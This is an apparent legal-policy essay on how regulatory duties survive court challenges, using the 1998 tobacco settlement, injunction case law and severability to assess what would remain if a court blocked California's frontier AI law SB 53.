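In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority over tobacco for the first time, arguing that nicotine is a drug. Its rule would have restricted sales to minors, banned billboards near schools and stopped companies from putting cigarette brands on clothing. The industry sued, and an appeals court ruled against the FDA in August 1998. In March 2000 the Supreme Court agreed, by five votes to four, that Congress had not given the agency power over tobacco.

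By then the companies had accepted many of the same limits in a contract. Dozens of states had sued them to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. Four states settled first, and in November 1998 the four largest manufacturers settled with the other 46. The companies agreed to pay those 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years, take down their billboards, stop using cartoon characters, end most branded merchandise and limit sponsorship. In return, the states gave up their claims.

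The Supreme Court's decision in 2000 did not free the tobacco companies from the settlement, which the states could still enforce in their own courts. In 2002 a California judge fined R.J. Reynolds $20 million for placing magazine advertisements that reached too many teenagers. An appeals court sent the amount back for reconsideration but agreed that the company had broken the settlement. Until Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco in 2009, the settlement imposed some of the limits that the agency could not.

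States also could not have imposed these limits by regulation. Massachusetts tried to ban outdoor cigarette advertising near schools, and in 2001 the Supreme Court held that federal law overrode the ban. The billboards stayed down because the companies had agreed to remove them.

The settlement also dealt with competitors that had not joined it. These smaller manufacturers could have undercut the big four, so the states passed laws making them pay into escrow accounts for each cigarette sold. Wholesalers and others challenged the whole arrangement as a cartel. A federal appeals court rejected one such suit in 2001, holding that companies that settle with a government are petitioning it and that antitrust law does not apply to them. The FTC later doubted that this defence, or one other, would protect the truck makers.

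The tobacco companies kept to the terms of the settlement but did not market less. Their spending on cigarette advertising and promotion rose from $6.7 billion in 1998 to $15.1 billion in 2003, most of it on price discounts, which the settlement did not restrict. A contract binds a firm only to the terms it lists, whereas a regulator with continuing authority can write a new rule when firms shift their spending.

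### Why one promise lasted and another did not

| Agreement | What the firms got | What they lost by leaving once the law was in doubt | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes, 1998 | An end to the states' lawsuits over health costs | Protection from those lawsuits | Limits still in force |
| Cars, 2019 | One looser standard for the whole country | Favourable terms if California won back its waiver | No signatory left before the waiver returned |
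| Trucks, 2023 | Easier terms under CARB's rules | Little, once CARB accepted federal trucks | Firms disowned it after two months |

One explanation is that a contract lasts when it settles claims that don't depend on the disputed rule and fails when it copies that rule. The cigarette settlement fits the first part well. The states' claims for health costs rested on their own laws, so the Supreme Court's ruling against the FDA did not reduce their value. California had no such claims against the truck makers. It offered them relief from its own rules, and that relief lost most of its value when the rules lost most of their force.

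The cigarette settlement survived even though it copied much of what the FDA had tried to impose. The truck agreement also resembled a regulator's rules, in this case CARB's, but it failed in court because it also bound the companies to meet particular sections of the state's code. A judge could hardly tell a suit on the contract from enforcement of the code. The car agreement had its own figures, so a court might have found it easier to treat as a separate promise, though nobody asked one to.

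Federal hostility is another possible explanation. Congress, the Justice Department and the FTC all moved against the truck agreement within a few months. The car makers faced an investigation that led to no action, and no federal agency tried to release the cigarette companies from their agreement. These three agreements fit both explanations. Distinguishing them would require a case in which the federal government tried to break a settlement of independent claims, or one in which it left alone a contract that copied a disputed rule.

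The order of events slightly favours the first explanation. The Justice Department's letters carried no penalty, and the FTC had not found that the companies broke the law. The companies could have told both agencies they would wait for a court ruling, as companies in a gap period often do. Instead, they gave up the agreement in writing at a time when keeping it would have cost them money and they lost little by leaving except California's goodwill.

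## Legal designs that keep a duty in force

The cigarette limits outlasted the FDA's defeat in court because the states could enforce them without relying on the FDA's powers. Legislators can give a law some of the same resilience before anyone challenges it. They can, for example, let the state punish conduct that took place during the lawsuit, or give people outside the agency the right to enforce the duty.

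### Punishment for conduct under an injunction

American law has not settled whether a state can punish a firm for breaking a law while an injunction blocked its enforcement, if the firm later loses the case. The best-known discussion is in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Edgar v. MITE Corp* (1982). An Illinois law required takeover bidders to give the state and the target company 20 days' notice, and barred them from communicating their offer to shareholders during that time. MITE, a Connecticut company, bid for an Illinois manufacturer without giving notice. It obtained an injunction that stopped Illinois from enforcing the law against its bid before publishing the offer, which it later dropped.

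Illinois appealed and indicated that it still meant to enforce the law against MITE. Most of the justices treated the dispute as live because a win for Illinois would expose MITE to civil and criminal liability. They then struck down the law, so they did not have to decide whether the injunction would have protected the company.

Justice John Paul Stevens thought that an injunction stops officials from enforcing a law only while the order lasts, and that a federal judge has no power to excuse anyone from obeying a valid law. Justice Thurgood Marshall, joined by Justice William Brennan, thought that judges do have that power, and that courts should presume an injunction gives permanent protection unless the order provides otherwise. Protection that could later be withdrawn would be of little use to someone deciding today whether to act. Because Marshall thought MITE was already protected,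 he considered the case moot, as FindLaw's *The Partial Birth Abortion Ban Act, Part Two* explains.

In the compliance inequality, the chance of later punishment (g) is close to one on Stevens's view and zero on Marshall's. Some scholars argue that the state should be free to punish firms once a higher court reverses the injunction. Others reply that judges have always had ways to protect people who relied on a mistaken order, and that the usual defences, such as lack of fair notice, are too narrow to protect them reliably. Judges could avoid most of the problem by stating in each injunction whether its protection is permanent.

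A 2021 Texas law banned most abortions after about six weeks and let any private person sue a provider for at least $10,000 per abortion. Providers could not defend themselves by citing a court decision that a higher court had since overruled. A federal judge blocked the law on 6 October 2021, and an appeals court suspended that order two days later. While the law was blocked, at least six of the state's roughly two dozen clinics resumed abortions after six weeks, according to the Center for Reproductive Rights, which represented providers. Many other doctors refused because they feared being sued later for abortions performed in those two days.

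The clinics had little time to reorganise, so some might have stayed closed to such patients even without the threat of liability. Still, the episode is the clearest evidence that retroactive liability can keep firms complying under an injunction. It also illustrates the main objection, because the threat deterred clinics from providing abortions that Supreme Court precedent still treated as constitutionally protected in 2021.

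An older rule protects some firms even without an injunction. *Oklahoma Operating Co. v. Love* (1920), a U.S. Supreme Court case, involved a laundry company. State commissioners had declared the company a monopoly, frozen its prices in 1913, and refused to lift the order when its costs rose. The company could get a court to review the prices only by breaking the order and appealing the penalty, which could reach $500 a day. In a related case, the commissioners had imposed the full penalty separately for each of three complaints about one price limit.

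Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that the penalties for breaking the price limits "might well deter even the boldest and most confident". The Court suspended them while the case continued. Even if the limits turned out to be lawful, the company would owe no penalties for the period of the lawsuit, provided it had "reasonable ground" to contest the limits.

This rule would reduce g to zero for any firm with a respectable argument, but it arose where a firm could get a hearing only by risking heavy penalties. Most firms can now ask a court to review a law before they break it. A frontier developer could do this with SB 53, and the $1 million fine would not deter it from suing, so the 1920 decision would probably give it little protection.

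Judges can also grant a firm an injunction on condition that it compensates others if it loses the case. When Illinois ordered lower telephone charges in Chicago in 1923, the telephone company won an injunction by agreeing to repay its customers if it lost. It lost in 1934 and had to refund more than ten years of overcharges. This works well for duties that involve money, but a developer that skips a safety test under an injunction cannot later provide the protection the test would have given the public in the meantime.

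Standstill agreements settle the same question by negotiation. In its agreement with xAI, Colorado gave up the option of punishing the company later. The state could instead have promised only to postpone enforcement, and asked xAI to agree to pause the time limits for bringing a case. xAI could then have avoided a lawsuit for the moment and still had a reason to comply. CARB kept the option of later enforcement against the truck makers, but Judge Coggins thought the risk of penalties too speculative, and the companies may have seen it the same way.

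### Laws that can lose a part and survive

Many statutes contain a severability clause, which asks courts to keep the rest of the law if they strike down part of it. Even without one, judges usually ask whether the remainder can work alone and whether the legislature would have wanted to keep it. Most of the conflict minerals rule survived in this way after the 2014 ruling against compelled declarations.

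Severability also affects liability for the past. A 1991 federal law banned most automated calls to mobile phones, and in 2015 Congress exempted calls made to collect debts owed to the government. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that this exemption unconstitutionally favoured one kind of speech, and removed it from the law. Companies that had made other automated calls then argued that the whole ban had been void from 2015 to 2020. A federal judge in Louisiana agreed, but a federal appeals court rejected the argument in 2021. Firms that had stopped complying because they expected the law to be struck down could therefore be sued for calls made throughout those five years. The justices indicated, however, that nobody should be penalised for debt calls that the exemption had allowed.

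Challengers can even end up worse off. In 2011 California's legislature passed two bills on redevelopment agencies, local bodies that used property tax to rebuild run-down districts. One bill abolished the agencies, and the other let them continue if they made payments to the state. The agencies sued. The California Supreme Court upheld the first bill and struck down the second, so about 400 agencies closed. A legislature could use this design deliberately by pairing a moderate duty with a harsher one that applies if a court strikes down the first. Firms that might win against the moderate duty would then have a reason not to challenge it.

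A fallback works badly if someone has to choose to activate it. A 1985 federal law gave Congress's chief auditor a role in automatic spending cuts. Its drafters doubted that this was constitutional, so they added a procedure for Congress to vote on the cuts if the courts struck down the auditor's role. The Supreme Court did so in July 1986. Congress approved that year's cuts within weeks, but future cuts were no longer automatic, and Congress rewrote the law in 1987. The insurance law of 1945 had a stronger fallback, because federal antitrust law would automatically apply again wherever a state failed to regulate.

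A fallback duty can fail in the same lawsuit as the main duty. If a court holds that a state may not regulate how companies develop AI models, a second duty on the same subject will fall too. The fallback therefore needs a different legal basis. For example, if a court strikes down a duty to publish a safety framework, the law could instead require companies to give the same document to the state in confidence, which would raise fewer free speech problems.

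### Enforcers whom the order does not bind

An injunction usually binds only the parties to the lawsuit and those acting with them. Six months after Judge Mazzant blocked the overtime rule, a Chipotle worker in New Jersey sued the company for overtime pay under the rule. The worker's lawyers argued that the injunction stopped only the Labor Department from enforcing the rule, so employees could still claim their pay. Mazzant held the worker and the lawyers in contempt. An appeals court overturned that decision in 2019 because the worker had not been a party to the original case and the department had not represented the worker in it.

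Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" raises the same possibility. xAI won an injunction in October 2026 in a lawsuit against state officials, but the law also lets victims sue for damages. Victims could argue that the injunction doesn't stop them from suing, though they would still have to defeat xAI's free speech argument in their own cases.

Once a court cancels an agency rule, private people have nothing to enforce. But a state statute stays in the code after a federal judge blocks it, so more of the duty can survive.

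General law is safer still because it doesn't depend on the contested statute. Legislators often add a savings clause to a new law to confirm that people can still sue under older laws, but these clauses sometimes fail. A federal car safety law preserved common-law liability, yet in 2000 the Supreme Court held 5–4 that a driver could not sue Honda for leaving an airbag out of a 1987 car. Federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several restraint systems, and a successful suit would have removed that choice. If Congress passes a frontier AI law that gives developers choices about testing, developers could use the same argument against injury claims.

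California's Unfair Competition Law is broader than most consumer statutes because it bans any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice, so a breach of almost any other law can support a claim. California's law on disclosing training data has no enforcement clause, and the Institute for Law & AI expects the attorney general to enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law.

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits used the same statute to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) names the plaintiffs as Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Their complaint lists five practices as unlawful, including recursive self-improvement,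 in which AI systems help build better AI systems, and the development of artificial general intelligence. No court had ruled by the time of that report.

*Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs allege the companies endanger public health and interfere with the use of property such as computer systems. The plaintiffs also say they diverted resources from other work to deal with these threats, which matters because a 2004 ballot measure limited private suits under the statute to plaintiffs who have lost money or property. In 2023 California's Supreme Court ruled that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff time to counter a practice that threatens its mission, as long as it did not do so merely to prepare a lawsuit.

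The nonprofits still have a difficult case, because they must show that building a powerful model is itself unlawful, mostly before the harm they fear has happened, and then persuade a single state judge to halt five of the largest AI developers. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers are sceptical of suits to prevent an AI disaster. But the suit shows that a ruling against SB 53 would not end developers' legal risk in California. If the companies lost the suit, it would hurt them far more than any fine under SB 53.

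Other plaintiffs are suing over harm they claim has already occurred. *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms* (Redmond, 2026) describes a suit on behalf of a 49-year-old Pennsylvania woman who blames long conversations with the chatbot for a severe psychiatric illness. Her law firm, led by the former New Jersey attorney general Matthew Platkin, also filed the nonprofits' case. Florida has sued OpenAI under the state's consumer law and the common law. According to the privacy group EPIC, the state wants the court to declare that OpenAI's sale of ChatGPT there is a public nuisance and breaches the company's duty of care.

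The threat of compensation claims gives a firm a reason to be careful, but usually only about harm that someone can trace back to it. A patient can try to link an illness to a chatbot, but if a company skips a test for biological weapons and no one is harmed, nobody can claim compensation. Private suits are therefore a weak replacement for a duty to test.

### Promises that become enforceable

A regulator whose powers are in doubt may still be able to punish a company for misleading people about what it does. Hackers broke into the systems of the hotel group Wyndham three times in 2008 and 2009 and stole the payment card details of more than 600,000 customers. The FTC sued in 2012, arguing that Wyndham's poor security was unfair to customers and that its privacy policy deceived them by promising safeguards the company did not have.

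Wyndham argued that Congress had never given the FTC power over data security. This was a serious argument until an appeals court rejected it in 2015, and the company settled a few months later. Even if Wyndham had won on that point, it would still have had to defend its privacy policy against the FTC's deception claim, because nobody disputed that the FTC could act against false statements to customers.

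A weakness of the design is that companies can promise less. In 1998 Marc Kasky, a San Francisco activist, sued Nike under California's Unfair Competition Law over its public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories. Nike argued that the First Amendment protected the statements as part of a public debate. California's Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that they were commercial speech, which the state can punish if it is false. Nike settled for $1.5 million in 2003. During the case, it declined to publish its corporate responsibility report, citing the lawsuit.

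OpenAI used vaguer terms in the framework it names for SB 53 than in its voluntary policy, which looks like a milder form of the same response. The voluntary policy is now the better basis for a deception claim because its promises are more specific. The Florida Attorney General's Office relies partly on OpenAI's public statements in its complaint. A plaintiff still has to show that a promise was specific enough to break and that it mattered to customers. Few people consider how a developer classifies cyber risk when choosing a chatbot, though a bank buying the same model might.

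A law that requires publication closes part of this gap, since a company cannot escape liability by staying silent. If a court blocks the requirement, a developer can withdraw its framework and give notice that it no longer follows it. A deception claim can then cover only the time when the promise was public. But reporters and employees would notice the withdrawal, so the embarrassment (part of R) may keep some developers from doing it.

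### Deadlines that fall before the ruling

A legislature can also make firms spend money early, so that they save less by stopping. In the earlier example, legal doubt cut the expected penalty to $600,000 against a saving of $1 million. An early deadline that made the firm spend more than $400,000 of that $1 million would keep it complying even without outside pressure. If an injunction removes all later punishment, the firm keeps complying only if the money it could still save is less than R alone.

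The mercury rule is the main case in which keeping a duty in force worked. It led Chief Justice Roberts to object that an agency can win this way even when its rule is unlawful. The objection is strong because utilities and their customers generally cannot recover the costs of complying from the federal government, and an agency that knows this has less reason to check its legal authority before it acts.

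Courts can suspend a rule while they review it, and early deadlines make them more likely to do so. To win a stay, a firm must show irreparable harm, such as money it must spend now and can never recover. An appeals court suspended the federal vaccination rule one day after its publication in November 2021, partly because its first deadlines were only weeks away. The Supreme Court suspended the Clean Power Plan even though its limits were distant, after seeing that many power plants had already complied with an earlier mercury rule by the time the Court ruled against it.

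The objection is weaker for duties that cost little. If a developer writes a safety plan that turns out to be unnecessary, it has lost some staff time. Legislators could reasonably set early deadlines for plans and record-keeping, and later ones for expensive equipment so that courts have time to rule. The design has limited use for AI in any case, because testing and monitoring are recurring costs and a developer saves most of the money whenever it stops. Secure data centres are an exception, because a company that has built stronger protection for its model weights would gain little by removing it.

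### Duties from other governments and from buyers

A ruling by an American court doesn't affect the European Union's AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against theft. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation of SB 53.

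Whether European rules protect people elsewhere depends on how easily a company can treat them differently. Before the EU's data protection law took effect in May 2018, Microsoft extended the main rights under it to customers worldwide. Facebook instead kept about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America outside the law by changing its terms so that their contracts were no longer with its Irish subsidiary. A developer tests a model once and sells it in many countries, so testing done for Europe is likely to cover users elsewhere too. Restrictions on users can easily vary by location, as Grok's do. The duties in the EU's AI Act depend on the developer placing the model on the European market, so a developer can also avoid them by holding the model back from Europe.

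Customers and insurers can require safety measures by contract, and no court has to find that they had authority to do so. But they want protection from their own losses, so a hospital that buys an AI system has little reason to pay for tests meant to prevent a pandemic elsewhere. Insurers can also withdraw coverage instead of setting conditions. In late 2025, several large American insurers asked state regulators to let them exclude AI claims from business policies.

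Government buyers face a legal limit that private customers don't. Wisconsin refused to buy from companies that had broken federal labour law three times within five years. In 1986 the Supreme Court unanimously held that federal law overrode this policy, because the state was using its purchases to punish conduct rather than to get better goods. If a court blocked SB 53 for conflicting with federal law, California could still ask its own AI suppliers for safety tests of the products it buys. Refusing to buy from any developer without a safety framework would be harder to defend.

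### If a court blocked SB 53 tomorrow

Suppose a frontier developer sues California and a federal judge grants a preliminary injunction on free speech grounds. Since *Trump v. CASA*, the order would normally protect only that developer. Its competitors would still have to comply with the whole law, and California could later seek penalties if they didn't.

| Duty of the developer that sued | Who could enforce it | Effect of the injunction |
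|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework under SB 53 and follow it | California's attorney general | Suspended |
| Report critical incidents under SB 53 | California's attorney general | Probably none, because the reports are not public statements |
| Not retaliate against staff who report risks | The employees themselves | Probably none |
| Publish and follow a framework in New York from January 2027 | New York's attorney general | None directly, though a similar lawsuit would become more attractive |
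| Assess and limit serious risks of models sold in Europe | The European Commission | None |
| Not mislead customers about safety | Federal and state consumer authorities | None, but the developer could withdraw its promises |
| Not cause injury or a public nuisance | Victims and attorneys general | None |

If the judge blocked the whole statute instead, older California law would still protect workers who report that their employer is breaking the law, but those who warned of a catastrophic risk that involved no lawbreaking would have much weaker protection.

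The injunction would remove little that directly prevents a dangerous release. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* notes that SB 53 does not prohibit deployment, require independent audits or require developers to be able to shut a model down. The analysis rates the law against its own demanding list of principles, but these omissions are clear either way.

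Now suppose the developer has revenue of $20 billion and could gain $10 million by releasing a model a week early, before it finishes the tests promised in its framework. With several enforcers, each has its own chance of prevailing, of reaching past conduct and of detecting the breach, so the firm complies when

R + the sum of q·g·p·F for every enforcer > c

Before the injunction, California might have an 80% chance of defending its law, a 50% chance of detecting the breach and a certain right to punish it. The expected fine is then $400,000. The injunction might reduce both the chance of defending the law and the chance of having the right to punish the breach to 50%, which cuts the expected fine to $125,000. A clause like the one in Texas, which made the right to punish certain again, would raise it only to $250,000. All three sums are far below $10 million.

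The other enforcers matter much more. If the developer expects a 5% chance of a $100 million European fine, that adds $5 million. A 1% chance of a $300 million judgment for deception or injury adds $3 million, and New York might add $400,000 once its law is in force. The total is then about $8.5 million with the injunction and $8.8 million without it, so the developer complies if R exceeds roughly $1.5 million either way. These figures are invented, and a developer that dismissed the European risk would comply only if R were much larger.

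The size of the fine determines whether gap-period liability is worth writing into a law. If California could fine the developer $60 million, the expected fine before the injunction would be $24 million, above the $10 million saving. With q and g at 50%, it would fall to $7.5 million, and California's law alone would no longer be enough to make the developer finish its tests. A clause that kept g at 100% would raise the expected fine to $15 million, and the developer would finish its tests despite the injunction.

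Counting a duty's enforcers overstates its security if one ruling could remove several of them. New York's law resembles California's, so a Supreme Court ruling against either on free speech grounds would probably end the publication duties in both. Karina Montoya of the Open Markets Institute, which has joined a brief defending California's training data law against xAI, warns that such a ruling would make it significantly harder for the public to govern AI. Congress could also remove all the state frontier laws at once by passing a preemption law, which might limit injury claims as well. Neither the ruling nor the preemption law would affect European law.

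The injunction would do the most damage for models that a developer uses only internally. SB 53 requires large developers to cover internal use in their frameworks. European duties may not yet apply to a model that nobody has sold there, customers have no contract for it, and the company may have made no public promise about it. Employees would be most likely to know if the company stopped its tests, so the whistleblower rules are the part of SB 53 that most needs to survive.
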